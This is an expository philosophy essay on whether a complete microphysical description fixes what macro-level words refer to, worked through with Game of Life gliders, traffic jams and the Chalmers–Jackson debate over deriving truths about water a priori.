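# Whether Low-Level Physical Descriptions Determine Reference to Macro-Level Objects

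## What it would mean for physics to fix reference, with a glider as example

Physics describes the world by its smallest components, the states they are in and the laws they follow. A complete statement of these is a microphysical description. Anything that does not appear in it as a basic component is a macro-level object or kind, and people mostly talk about these, such as flowers, ships, cats and water. Reference is the relation between a word, a concept or an internal state of some system and what it stands for. A word's extension is the collection of all the things it applies to. Whether a microphysical description determines what macro-level words refer to is partly a problem in the philosophy of language, which covers how words get their referents, and partly one in metaphysics and the philosophy of science, which cover how large things depend on small ones.

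People often conflate several claims when their first reaction is that physics must fix reference, since nothing else could if the world contains only particles. These claims are easier to distinguish in a toy world whose entire physics can be stated in three sentences.

### A world with one law

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, and Gardner (1970) popularized it in *The Game of Life, Part I*, using counters to represent live cells. *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), a memo, proposed Life as a simplified model of the whole world, and philosophers have used it that way since.

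The world is a grid of square cells, each live or dead, and time passes in steps called generations. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Dennett (1991) states the law compactly in *Real Patterns*. In the next generation, a cell with exactly two live neighbours keeps its present state, a cell with exactly three is live whatever its present state, and every other cell is dead. Chance plays no part, and there are no hidden variables.

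Now number the columns from the left and the rows from the top, so that (2,1) is the cell in column 2, row 1. Start with five live cells: (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3). Life players call this pattern a glider. Here are its first generations, with # for a live cell:

```
gen. 0      gen. 1      gen. 2      gen. 3      gen. 4
. # . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
. . # .     # . # .     . . # .     . # . .     . . # .
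# # # .     . # # .     # . # .     . . # #     . . . #
. . . .     . # . .     . # # .     . # # .     . # # #
```

Two cells illustrate the law. Cell (2,1) initially has only one live neighbour, (3,2), so it dies. Cell (1,2) is dead but has three live neighbours, (2,1), (1,3) and (2,3), so it comes alive. Applying the law to every nearby cell gives generation 1, and three more rounds give generation 4, in which the live cells are (3,2), (4,3), (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). These are the original coordinates with 1 added to each, so the same shape has reappeared one cell further along the diagonal. This repeats every four generations until the shape meets other live cells.

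At generation 8 the live cells are (4,3), (5,4), (3,5), (4,5) and (5,5). None of these was live at the start. Anyone watching the screen would say that the glider has moved two cells down and two to the right, and Dennett writes of "one and the same glider", changing shape as it moves. But at the level of cells nothing moves, because each cell has a fixed place and can only switch on and off.

### Four questions about the glider

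At least four things could be meant by asking whether the cells settle the facts about the glider.

- Supervenience: could two boards agree in every cell at every generation and still differ in where their gliders are?
- A priori entailment: could a reasoner who knew the law and the state of every cell, and who had the concept of a glider, work out by reasoning alone where the gliders are?
- Reference: do the cells give the word "glider" one referent?
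- Persistence: does anything make the pattern at generation 8 the same glider as the pattern at generation 0?

In Life the supervenience question and the entailment question are easy. Two boards with identical cells throughout have identical gliders, and a short program could search the grid and list them. (Outside toy worlds the entailment question is much harder, and philosophers still dispute whether truths about water follow from physics in this way.)

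The word "glider" could refer only to the arrangement at generation 0, or to the five live cells in any of the phases shown above. It could also refer to the whole three-by-three block, including its dead cells, or to that block plus a margin of dead cells, since live cells right next to a glider usually disrupt it. Or it could refer to the entire track that the pattern leaves through time. These candidates give different counts and sizes. At generation 1, the board contains no gliders if the word covers only the starting arrangement, but one if it covers every phase. A glider's size could be five cells, nine, or more. Two people could disagree about these answers while agreeing on the state of every cell at every generation.

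Collisions also make it unclear whether a glider persists. The online pattern lexicon *Conway's Game of Life* lists a collision called the 180-degree kickback, in which two gliders meet and a single glider comes out, with its direction reversed and no debris left behind. That glider could be either of the original two, turned around, or a new one produced by the collision. A complete cell-by-cell record of the collision does not settle which it is.

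*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that do not. It uses the theory of autopoiesis, on which a living thing is a system that keeps producing its own organisation. This is a serious account of what it takes for a glider to last, and it draws on the glider's own workings. But its standard of survival comes from the theory, which someone had to choose to apply to the board.

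### Supervenience, and what it leaves open

The claim that the small facts fix the large ones has an exact form. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when, in the slogan of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The word "cannot" makes this a claim about every possible case, so the definition ranges over possible worlds, that is, over complete ways things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* gives the version that philosophers call strong supervenience. With x ~B y for "x and y have exactly the same B-properties", and ~A likewise, A strongly supervenes on B if and only if

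∀w₁ ∀w₂ ∀x in w₁ ∀y in w₂ (x ~B y → x ~A y).

Weak supervenience makes the same demand only of individuals within a single world. Life shows why the difference matters. Let the individuals be regions of the board, let B be the states of their cells at one instant, and let A be the property of containing something that will travel diagonally if left alone. Under Conway's law, any two regions with the same B also match in A. In a world where the law keeps every cell in the same state for ever, a glider's five live cells would not travel. So if we include worlds with different laws, A supervenes only weakly on B. Strong supervenience then requires adding the law to B, which is one reason to count the laws as part of a microphysical description. The alternative is to consider only worlds that share Conway's law, but then "cannot" means only "cannot, given the laws".

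A global version also compares whole worlds. If two worlds have the same overall distribution of B-properties, they have the same overall distribution of A-properties. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, explains the need for this version with a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper depend only on the ink, whereas being a dollar depends on who printed it and where. Reference is surely more like being a dollar than like the shape of the ink.

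Supervenience is only a pattern of covariation, and it can hold where there is no dependence. In Bennett's example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the sum can never vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a supervenience claim also need not be knowable a priori, even when it holds with the strongest kind of necessity. So answering yes to the supervenience question does not commit us to answering yes to the entailment question.

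Glider facts can supervene on cell facts without the cell facts determining what "glider" means. Each candidate meaning of "glider" corresponds to a function that takes the complete history of a Life board and returns a list of gliders. One function corresponds to "five live cells in any phase", and another to "three-by-three block". Any function gives the same output for the same input, which is all supervenience requires. The sentence "glider facts supervene on cell facts" is therefore true on every candidate meaning, so its truth gives no reason to prefer one of them. Anyone who asserts the sentence has either already chosen a meaning or left the choice open without noticing.

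An obvious reply is that players of the Game of Life are outside the board, whereas speakers in the real world are made of particles too. A full microphysical description therefore covers their brains, their upbringing and every time they used a word. Two worlds alike in every particle would then presumably be alike in what their inhabitants refer to.

Most physicalists would accept that reference supervenes on the physical facts, and anyone who thinks those facts fix everything else seems to have little reason to reject it. But this claim is weaker than it appears, because it doesn't guarantee that a word has a single referent. Suppose a word in our world has three candidate referents that fit all the facts equally well, with nothing to make one of them correct, which philosophers call indeterminacy of reference. A particle-for-particle duplicate of our world would contain the same word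 with the same three candidates, so reference would still supervene perfectly. And where a word does have a single referent, we can't tell from supervenience alone which facts about speakers and their surroundings gave it that referent.

### Reduction and its bridge principles

Perhaps covariation is simply too weak, and what physics really offers is derivation. The standard account comes from the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. On his model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* presents it, a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one when its laws follow logically from the lower-level theory, if necessary with the help of extra statements that link the two vocabularies. Philosophers call these extra statements bridge principles. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* writes the textbook form as

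∀x (Fx ⇔ Px),

where F is a term of the higher-level theory and P a term of the lower-level one. Everything that is F is P, and the other way round.

The higher-level law that a glider, left alone, moves one cell diagonally every four generations can be reduced to Conway's law. Conway's law does not entail it alone, because the word "glider" does not occur in Conway's law. The reduction also needs a bridge principle, which says that something is a glider if and only if it is a three-by-three block whose live cells form one of sixteen arrangements (four phases for each of the four diagonal directions). The higher-level law then follows by the calculation from generation 0 to generation 4 above, repeated for the other phases and directions. It still needs the clause "left alone". Dennett observes that generalisations at this level need provisos such as "provided nothing encroaches", since a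 stray bit of debris can wreck a glider.

That derivation assumed the bridge principle, which connects the macro-level term to what it refers to, as a premise. Nagel allowed that such a link could be a connection of meaning, a convention that somebody lays down, or an empirical fact. For gliders it looks like a convention, since Life players named the travelling pattern and could have used the name for only one of its phases. "Water is H₂O" looks like an empirical fact, which chemists had to discover. A convention needs people to adopt it, while an empirical link needs evidence, which the microphysical description may or may not already contain.

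Later critics, the New Wave reductionists, think Nagel had the order backwards. In their view, scientists first find something in the lower-level theory that behaves very much as the higher-level theory requires, then infer the link from the resemblance, rather than starting with bridge principles and deriving the higher-level theory. This seems closer to real practice. Someone who knew only Conway's law might notice a small recurring pattern that moves diagonally, hear Life players talk about gliders, and infer that this pattern is what they mean.

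But resemblance between theories is an imprecise guide to reference. A related family of models treats reduction as a mapping between mathematical structures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. Ulises Moulines objected that such a mapping could hold between theories with entirely unrelated subject matters. The glider raises a milder version of this problem. The five live cells and the nine-cell block move at the same speed and in the same direction, so both fit the law of glider motion equally well.

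Another difficulty for bridge principles is multiple realization, in which one higher-level kind has many different lower-level bases. The stock example is pain, which might be a type of brain state in a human and something else entirely in a robot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes how philosophers use this to argue against reduction. They argue that mental types are multiply realizable, so they are not identical with physical types, and therefore psychology does not reduce to physical theory. The most controversial premise is that mental types are multiply realizable.

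The glider is a mild case because its sixteen arrangements can all be listed. In a much stranger case, one could in principle build a universal computer on the Life board from streams of gliders and other parts, and have it play chess. William Poundstone, whose estimate Dennett quotes, put a self-reproducing version at about 10¹³ cells, which would need a screen about three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell. A stream of gliders on that screen might also be a string of symbols and the move "rook takes queen", and a silicon chip running the same program would make the same move without any gliders.

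All of this is consistent with supervenience, which requires boards with the same cells to make the same chess moves but also allows boards with different cells to make them. However, the right-hand side of the bridge principle for "rook takes queen" becomes an open-ended list of alternatives. Nothing at the level of cells determines where the list should stop, so someone who already knows what counts as the move has to compile it.

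### Dennett's test for a real pattern

So far, every way of getting from cells to "glider" has depended on a choice that someone made. It would help if facts about the world made some choices better than others. Dennett offers a test that does roughly this.

Dennett starts with six printed frames of 900 dots each. One program produced them all by printing alternating black and white bars, ten dots wide, and adding a different amount of random noise to each frame. Transmitting a frame dot by dot, which he calls sending the bit map, takes 900 bits. A nearly clean frame can be described much more briefly as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for the following dots". In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this description is no shorter than the bit map. Dennett connects this with Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random when nothing appreciably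 shorter than the series itself will specify it. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

The glider passes this test. On a board of 100 by 100 cells, the bit map of one generation takes 10,000 bits. Listing the positions of five live cells takes about 66, and giving one position and one of the sixteen glider arrangements takes about 17. Treating the pattern as a glider reduces the computation even more. To find where it will be after 200 generations, one can apply Conway's law to 10,000 cells 200 times, or add 50 to each coordinate. The reduction in computation is arguably more important than the shorter description, since the board's starting state and the law already give a short description of the whole history. Dennett also puts great weight on prediction, which at this level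 is fast and a little risky.

Dennett argues that a name for a frame must belong to a general system that could transmit any frame. This answers the objection that if each frame could have its own proper name, a single letter could transmit the noisiest frame, and pure noise would count as a real pattern. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, so a system with a name for each of them needs names up to 900 bits long, and naming frames no longer saves bits. The word "glider" still does, because one word and a small table of arrangements work for every position on every board.

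The reply works, though description lengths still depend somewhat on the coding language. A language with a one-symbol word for some peculiar shape will give that shape a short description. Between any two general-purpose languages, the difference in length never exceeds a fixed amount, which is trivial for vast data but not for a single glider.

The test gives "glider" something real to refer to, and it counts against many silly candidates, such as "this glider up to generation 3 and an empty corner of the board afterwards". But it still leaves more than one candidate, because "glider" could refer to the five live cells or to the nine-cell block. Anyone who knows the position and phase of one can work out the other, so the two descriptions take the same number of bits.

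Dennett accepts more serious ties. He imagines two people betting on the next items in a stream of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that gives fewer errors but takes more work for each prediction. Both get rich. According to Dennett, both patterns are real, and Jones and Brown may not even agree on which parts of the data are pattern and which are noise. He adds a case in which two people agree exactly about everything a machine will do but interpret it as two different computers, because they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says that the question of which computer it really is has no answer, and that observers choose between such patterns on practical grounds.

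### A jam that moves backwards

Some ordinary objects, such as traffic jams, behave like gliders. On a single-lane road divided into numbered slots, with traffic heading towards the higher numbers, ten cars stand still in slots 1 to 10. Every second, the car at the front pulls away and another car arrives from behind and stops at the back of the queue. The jam occupies slots 0 to 9 after one second and slots −9 to 0 after ten seconds. It has moved ten slots backwards, although no car has moved backwards.

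The positions of the cars fix the position of the jam, and a reasoner who had the concept of a jam could work out where it is from where the cars are. It is less clear what "the jam" covers, for example whether it includes the car now braking two slots behind the queue. All ten of the original cars have driven off by the tenth second, yet a traffic reporter would still call it the same jam. The glider's cells stay where they are and change state, whereas the jam's parts are replaced, like the planks of a ship under repair. Now suppose the police wave the middle cars into a side street, leaving two shorter jams that creep backwards along the road. The exact positions of all the cars don't determine which of the two, if either, is the jam that began at eight o'clock.

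## Water: deriving a kind from a complete particle description

Someone who has the concept of a traffic jam can find the jam from the positions of the cars. Water is a harder case because people used the word for thousands of years before anyone knew about molecules. It isn't obvious that even a complete list of molecules would let a reasoner work out where the water is.

Horgan (1984), in *Supervenience and Cosmic Hermeneutics*, called this kind of task cosmic hermeneutics. Laplace had imagined a demon that knows every force and every position at one instant and calculates all past and future motions from them. Horgan called that calculation cosmic number crunching. Cosmic hermeneutics is the further task of reading off all the other facts about the world, such as that this bucket contains water.

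McLaughlin (2000), in *Herméneutique cosmique*, lists what the demon would need besides the physical facts. It would have to know that these are all the physical facts and that nothing else exists, since ghosts that never affect matter could exist without changing the position of any particle. It would have to understand each sentence whose truth it was judging. If it lived in the world, it would have to know who, where and when it was. It would apparently also need to know identities such as "water is H₂O", because someone can understand that sentence without knowing that it is true.

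McLaughlin points out that the need for identities is compatible with supervenience. If water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else, so two worlds with the same particles still have the same water. But if the demon needs such an identity, it can't get from particles to water by reasoning alone.

### Twin Earth

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave the main reasons for thinking that the demon would need the identity as an extra premise. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes, rain and taps has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and her twin would both have described "water" as the clear, drinkable stuff that falls from the sky. Putnam held that her word nevertheless referred to H₂O and her twin's to XYZ.

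If he is right, the description in a speaker's head doesn't fix what the word refers to. Causal theories of reference explain the difference by how the word came to be used. People attach a word to samples around them, the word covers whatever has the same underlying nature as those samples, and later speakers pick up the reference from earlier ones. Kripke made a similar argument about names. Suppose a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and his friend Gödel stole the proof. "Gödel" would still refer to the thief, even when used by people whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved the theorem.

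Kripke also held that "water" refers to the same stuff in every possible situation we describe with it. "Water is H₂O" is then necessary, although chemists had to discover it. This seems to be a problem for the demon, because a truth that takes an experiment to discover shouldn't be derivable by reasoning alone.

But the experiment might only be needed to find out which kind of world we live in. *Can Reductive Explanations Be Constructed A Priori?*, a chapter that is critical of the derivation, sets this idea out clearly. Take three complete microphysical descriptions that differ only in the composition of the watery stuff, P(H₂O), P(XYZ) and P(ABC). Then a speaker who understands "water" supposedly knows three conditionals:

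- if P(H₂O) is true, water is H₂O;
- if P(XYZ) is true, water is XYZ;
- if P(ABC) is true, water is ABC.

She can know all three without knowing which description is true. Philosophers call the function from descriptions to referents the word's primary intension. On this view, Twin Earth does not count against a priori derivation, because we reach Putnam's verdict without making observations, by working out from a description of the surroundings what "water" would refer to there.

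### What goes into the base

Chalmers and Jackson (2001) give the best-known defence of the derivation in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. They start from the microphysical truths and add three things, each to close a gap in the derivation.

- P contains all the microphysical truths in the language of a completed physics, including the fundamental laws.
- T is a "that's all" statement. P alone is compatible with angels, so it doesn't entail that there are none. T rules them out by saying that the world is a minimal one satisfying the rest of the base, with nothing added.
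- I is a "you are here" marker. If the universe contains both Earth and Twin Earth, an objective map of it doesn't tell a reader which planet she is on, and so leaves open whether the stuff she calls water is H₂O or XYZ. I consists of two truths, "I am A" and "now is B", where A and B are descriptions that single out one person and one time.
- Q contains all the truths about conscious experience, that is, what it is like to be each subject at each moment. Chalmers and Jackson add it because being red or hot arguably has something to do with the experiences a thing causes, and many philosophers deny that such experiences follow from P.

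Let M be an ordinary truth about natural phenomena, such as "water covers much of this planet". Chalmers and Jackson claim that the conditional PQTI → M can be known a priori. They exclude psychological, social and evaluative truths from M, and assume that speakers use their words without deferring to experts.

Adding Q matters a good deal here because, according to Chalmers and Jackson, we rely on how things look and feel when we apply "water" and "tiger", just as we do with "green". P, T and I would therefore yield truths about water only if they also yielded the truths about experience, and Chalmers and Jackson leave open whether they do. So their argument doesn't show that a particle description is enough to find the water, even with T and I added. One could try to do without Q by using only the liquid's behavior, such as how it flows, freezes and dissolves salt. That would pick out the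 same stuff on Earth, though perhaps not through our concept of water.

### From particles to the sea

The derivation has two stages. The first goes from the particles to a large-scale description that still uses only the language of physics, and the second goes from that description to ordinary words.

Suppose P includes the position of every nucleus. The demon searches for oxygen nuclei with two hydrogen nuclei about a tenth of a nanometre away. In a cubic centimetre of a lake it finds about 3.3 × 10²² of these groups, with a total mass of about one gram. It tracks them and finds that they slide past one another and settle into the shape of the basin. Repeating this everywhere, it finds a layer of such groups, with some dissolved ions, covering about 361 million of the planet's 510 million square kilometres. The demon has not yet used the word "water". Chalmers and Jackson say that this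 stage "involves only a change of scale". They are willing to add to P the principle that a whole has the summed mass of its parts, if anyone doubts that we can know it a priori.

The demon now combines the result with Q and I. It finds that this is the liquid that looks clear to the people around it, that they drink, and that they have had in front of them when they said "water". Elpidorou, in *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, a critique, reconstructs the rest of the derivation as a short argument:

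1. H₂O covers most of the Earth.
2. H₂O is the watery stuff of our acquaintance.
3. Water is the watery stuff of our acquaintance.
4. Therefore, water covers most of the Earth.

Lines 1 and 2 are meant to follow from PQTI, and line 3 from understanding the word. "Watery" is short for a long list of familiar features, such as being liquid, clear and drinkable.

Chalmers and Jackson also argue by elimination. A sceptic might grant the whole base and still doubt that there is water in the sea. P includes what is really there, so the doubt can't rest on an illusion. Nor can it rest on a hidden difference in composition or a false belief about the past. They find no other way M could be false.

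No human could hold P in mind, let alone search it. Chalmers and Jackson reply that a truth is a priori if someone could know it in principle, and they imagine a machine that stores P, does the calculations, reproduces experiences from Q, and lets its user zoom in on any part of the world. In *Constructing The World*, Chalmers (2012) develops this machine into the Cosmoscope. He argues that someone with a Cosmoscope could work out any ordinary truth, and that the device only gives access to what is already in the base.

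### Doing without a definition

Chalmers and Jackson argue that the derivation doesn't need a definition of "water", although line 3 looks like one. If it did need one, that would be a problem, because philosophers' attempts to define terms have rarely succeeded. Chalmers and Jackson use an example from Edmund Gettier, in which Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet nearly everyone who hears the story judges that it isn't knowledge.

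They reach this verdict from a description that doesn't contain the word "know". They also reach it without a definition of knowledge, since decades of attempts have produced none that is widely accepted. Philosophers test proposed definitions against verdicts like this one. On this view, understanding a concept is largely the ability to say what it applies to, given enough detail about a situation.

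"Water" works similarly. If two different liquids turned out to fill the lakes in roughly equal amounts, Chalmers and Jackson think we would say there are two sorts of water, so water can't be defined as *the* unique watery stuff. But if one liquid filled almost everything and another turned up only in small pockets, we might count only the dominant one as water. Each definition we try runs into another awkward case, though we can still judge the cases fairly easily.

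The verdicts can vary between speakers. One speaker might use "water" for the liquid that comes out of taps and know nothing of oceans, while another uses it for the liquid in the ocean and knows nothing of taps. Different conditionals are then a priori for the two speakers. The derivation still works, but the demon needs to know whose word it is interpreting.

### Block and Stalnaker's counterexamples

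Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that truths about water do not follow a priori from microphysics. In one of their cases, someone on Twin Earth receives a full microphysical description of H₂O boiling. Her word "boil" refers to a process that XYZ undergoes, so she would rightly say that if there were H₂O behaving like that, it wouldn't be boiling. They argued that no one could therefore deduce from the description alone that the H₂O is boiling.

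Chalmers and Jackson answer that her remark judges a merely imagined situation, given what her own planet is like. The derivation concerns what to say if the description turns out to be true of one's own surroundings. The same distinction applies to heat. People whose heat sensations are caused by something other than molecular motion might truly say that molecular motion would not be heat even if it caused such sensations. We can still know a priori that whatever mainly causes our heat sensations is heat.

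In another case, a woman on Earth knows nothing about molecules. She reads a microphysical description of boiling water and can't tell that it is about water, because for all she knows it describes some other liquid elsewhere. Chalmers and Jackson agree that she can't, and say this is why the base includes I. They similarly rely on T to exclude "ghost heat", an extra nonphysical substance that does everything molecular motion does, since P alone doesn't exclude it.

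These replies work, partly because the base has been expanded to meet the objections. Another passage by Block and Stalnaker raises a harder problem. They say that when we judge from the armchair what "water" would refer to, we rely on theories and methods absorbed from our scientific culture as well as on our concepts. For instance, we expect the world to be fairly simple and to contain natural kinds. If those expectations came from experience, and our verdicts depend on them, the verdicts aren't a priori.

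Chalmers and Jackson point out that we can also apply "water" to imagined worlds that are not simple. Our belief that the world is simple can't justify those verdicts, since it is false in those worlds. Chalmers later added his "front-loading" argument. If some empirical information E seems necessary for getting from PQTI to M, we can add it to the antecedent, giving "if PQTI and E, then M". Knowing this conditional no longer requires evidence for E. And if E follows a priori from PQTI, as a claim about the world's simplicity presumably would, we can then remove E from the antecedent.

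This is a good argument against someone who says that a particular fact is missing from the base. It is less effective if experience has given us a way of judging, because that isn't a statement we can move into the antecedent. Chalmers and Jackson would say that experience merely caused us to have the concept, but it's hard to separate having a concept from knowing about the world.

### Concept or theory?

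Polger presses this point in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*. He grants that people can make correct judgements about water in hypothetical cases, and that the comparison with Gettier is fair. But he doubts that the judgements come from concepts alone in either case. Philosophers who hear Gettier's story may be using a tacit theory of knowledge, and the demon may be using a tacit theory of how kinds of stuff relate to their parts. Polger quotes Terence Horgan and David Henderson, who observe that what we learn *while* acquiring a concept isn't always something we learn *by virtue of* acquiring it. A child who learns the word "water" also learns that water puts out fires, but nobody would count that as part of the word's meaning.

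Chalmers and Jackson argue that the Gettier case shows that Block and Stalnaker's position is flawed, since any argument from the lack of definitions would also rule out a priori knowledge about "knowledge". Polger replies that Chalmers and Jackson have assumed what they needed to prove, that our verdict on Smith is purely conceptual. They could instead say that the conditionals are a priori without being conceptual truths. He thinks that position has a serious drawback, because it commits physicalists to substantial knowledge of the world that comes neither from experience nor from meaning.

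Identities raise a related disagreement. Block and Stalnaker held that identities don't have explanations, so someone could add "water is H₂O" to the physical facts as a further premise. Chalmers and Jackson compare this with denying that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Someone might accept that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, published it under the name "Mark Twain", and was the source of our present use of that name, but insist that Twain never existed. There seems to be no further fact that this person doesn't know. The example is convincing, but it relies on a description that includes books, names and uses of names, none of which appear as such in a list of particles.

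### Is the large-scale description really in P?

In *Cosmic hermeneutics*, Byrne (1999) objected to Chalmers's earlier version of the argument on the grounds that nobody has a completed physics, so nobody knows what P contains or what follows from it. Chalmers and Jackson answer that they need P to yield only the masses, positions and motions of large things, and that a physics that didn't do so would hardly count as complete. According to Elpidorou, Byrne and others also objected that we can't simply assume a microphysical description lets a reasoner derive line 2 of the argument above, that H₂O is the watery stuff of our acquaintance.

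Elpidorou tries to show why water can't be derived from a complete particle description. He says that the derivation depends on what he calls the Conceptual Competence Principle, the claim that, given any complete microphysical description of a world, a subject who is competent with a macrophysical concept can determine the concept's extension a priori. Chalmers and Jackson must therefore either give reasons for the principle or say that it is simply part of what competence means.

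Elpidorou argues that ordinary speakers give us no reason to think that a complete particle description lets us derive what "water" refers to. They can say what the word refers to when the description uses familiar terms such as "clear" and "drinkable", but not when it is a list of molecules, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept. Elpidorou thinks they lack bridge principles from particles to ordinary things, and that an ideal reasoner would lack these too. This answers the obvious objection that speakers merely lack the memory and computing power.

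If the bridge principles were part of having the concept "water", anyone with the concept would already know which arrangements of molecules are water. Most people don't know this, and the derivation would be trivial if they did. Chalmers has suggested that such knowledge might play only an enabling role. For example, someone needs experience to acquire the concept of a red sensation, but no further evidence to know that a red sensation isn't a number. Elpidorou answers that knowing what water consists of gives a person the answer, in addition to letting her entertain the conditional.

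Alternatively, P could include the principles. Chalmers (2014), in *More Thoughts on Constructing the World (David Chalmers)*, allows bridge laws in a base and would include laws linking physics to experience in his own. He excludes them only for the thesis that microphysical truths alone are enough. But if the base included a separate law for every word, such as "water" or "kangaroo", there would be nothing left to derive.

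The remaining possibility is that the reasoner can work the principles out. Elpidorou denies this, because the reasoner would first have to know which collections of particles form a single system. He says density won't help, since one can't measure a thing's mass or volume without knowing which particles belong to it. Overlapping paths won't help either, since the reasoner would still need to know how much overlap is enough. He compares P to an array of pixels. The array fixes the picture in some sense, but a subject who has only the array needs more information to tell what the picture represents.

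This objection seems weaker for water than he thinks. Chalmers and Jackson talk about the density of matter in a *region*, and coordinates alone can specify one. The demon can count the molecules in every cubic metre of space without deciding where any object begins or ends, and that is all it needs for the sentence about how much of the Earth has water on it. Boundaries are a far more serious problem for words like "cat", which we use to count things.

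The pixel comparison raises another worry, because a person who sees the lake on the screen of Chalmers and Jackson's machine relies on human eyes and human habits of grouping. Stephen Yablo has argued that this kind of sensibility plays a role in getting from microscopic to macroscopic knowledge. Chalmers and Jackson think the machine only processes information on a priori grounds. But if its user recognises the lake by an ability that isn't reasoning, a demon without that ability might have to reconstruct the ability from the facts about human brains and experiences in P and Q.

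*Can Reductive Explanations Be Constructed A Priori?* rejects the derivation more directly. According to that chapter, constructing a reductive explanation is partly a posteriori in a way that goes beyond knowing P, even for "water covers most of the Earth". In the book it comes from, non-causal laws of composition connect large things to small ones. If physics includes such laws, Chalmers and Jackson can again include them in P, but this makes the list of premises longer.

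### What "water" leaves open

The composition of real water casts doubt on the assumption, made so far, that "water" has one extension and the only difficulty is finding it. Pure liquid water contains a few ions, because about two molecules in every billion split apart at room temperature. Seawater is about 3.5 per cent dissolved salts. *Can Reductive Explanations Be Constructed A Priori?* therefore takes "water is H₂O" to mean that samples of water consist "overwhelmingly" of H₂O molecules, but it gives no numerical threshold. We call seawater water but don't call tea water, even though tea contains a higher proportion of H₂O.

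Isotopes make it even harder to say what counts as water. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 in seawater is deuterium, which has a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. In heavy water, D₂O, all the hydrogen is deuterium. Heavy water is about 11 per cent denser than ordinary water, freezes at 3.8 °C, and is toxic to mammals in high proportions. It counts as water if sameness of underlying nature means having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but not if that nature includes the isotopes.

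The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that nothing settled whether "water" covered D₂O before chemists discovered deuterium in the 1930s. Earlier speakers had pointed at samples and meant stuff of that kind, but the samples belonged to both a broader kind and a narrower one. LaPorte says that when chemists called D₂O a form of water, they made the word more precise rather than discovering what it had always meant. This is also a problem for causal theories of reference, since causal contact with a sample doesn't determine which of its kinds the word covers.

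"Jade", a more familiar example, covers two minerals, jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium) and nephrite (a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron). Chalmers and Jackson discuss it because Block and Stalnaker had used it, along with "rheumatism", which doctors kept as the name of a general syndrome after finding that it covered several diseases. On the standard story, people found two substances under one name and decided that there were two sorts of jade. LaPorte adds that Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for a very long time before jadeite arrived from Burma, and that they recognised jadeite as a different stone but came to call it jade anyway. People treated gold differently, and do not count iron pyrites as a second sort of gold.

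Chalmers and Jackson accept that our concepts are probably highly indeterminate. They suggest that "rheumatism" may have had another, equally rational history in which it came to refer to the most common disease. They treat such cases as mild changes of concept that make a word's unsettled extension more settled. At each time, the facts about the world determine a priori how settled the extension is.

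This is consistent, and it rescues the claim of a priori entailment, but it means that a perfect derivation can leave a word with more than one candidate referent. Suppose the demon receives every fact about minerals and speakers up to 1700, and someone asks whether the jade-carvers' word covers jadeite. The right output may be that there is no answer. The later history would show the demon how people went on to use the word, but not that the carvers of 1700 had already meant that. Chalmers and Jackson say that such cases are exceptions. For everyday purposes they are, since tap water is water on any of these readings.

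### If the particles have no positions

The derivation began with the positions of nuclei. Chalmers and Jackson explicitly assume that P includes or implies the position, velocity and mass of microscopic things. For simplicity, they suggest assuming something like Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions. They think their thesis can also hold under other interpretations, with more complications.

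The complications are greatest for people who think the fundamental description consists only of a quantum state and a law for how it changes. The state is a vector in a Hilbert space, and an operator called the Hamiltonian, H, determines how it changes over time. The vector alone does not specify how to divide the system into parts, such as a molecule and its surroundings. That division requires writing the Hilbert space as a product of two smaller spaces, which can be done in infinitely many ways.

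A space with four dimensions is enough to show the problem. Call its basis states e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄, and let the state be

ψ = (e₁ + e₄)/√2.

The labelling e₁ = 00, e₂ = 01, e₃ = 10, e₄ = 11 divides the space into two two-state parts. Under this labelling, ψ is (00 + 11)/√2, and the two parts are entangled, so neither has a definite state of its own. Under another labelling, e₁ = 00, e₂ = 10, e₃ = 11, e₄ = 01, the same ψ is (00 + 01)/√2. The first part is then in state 0, the second is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and the two are not entangled. The vector alone doesn't determine which labelling to use.

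In *Quantum Mereology*, Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh try to recover from the Hamiltonian a preferred division into system and environment, under which the system behaves almost classically. The system's most stable states should not rapidly become more entangled with the environment, and they should stay concentrated around something like a classical path. Their procedure searches for the division with the least combined entanglement growth and spreading. This resembles Dennett's test for real patterns, since it selects divisions that make the world easy to predict.

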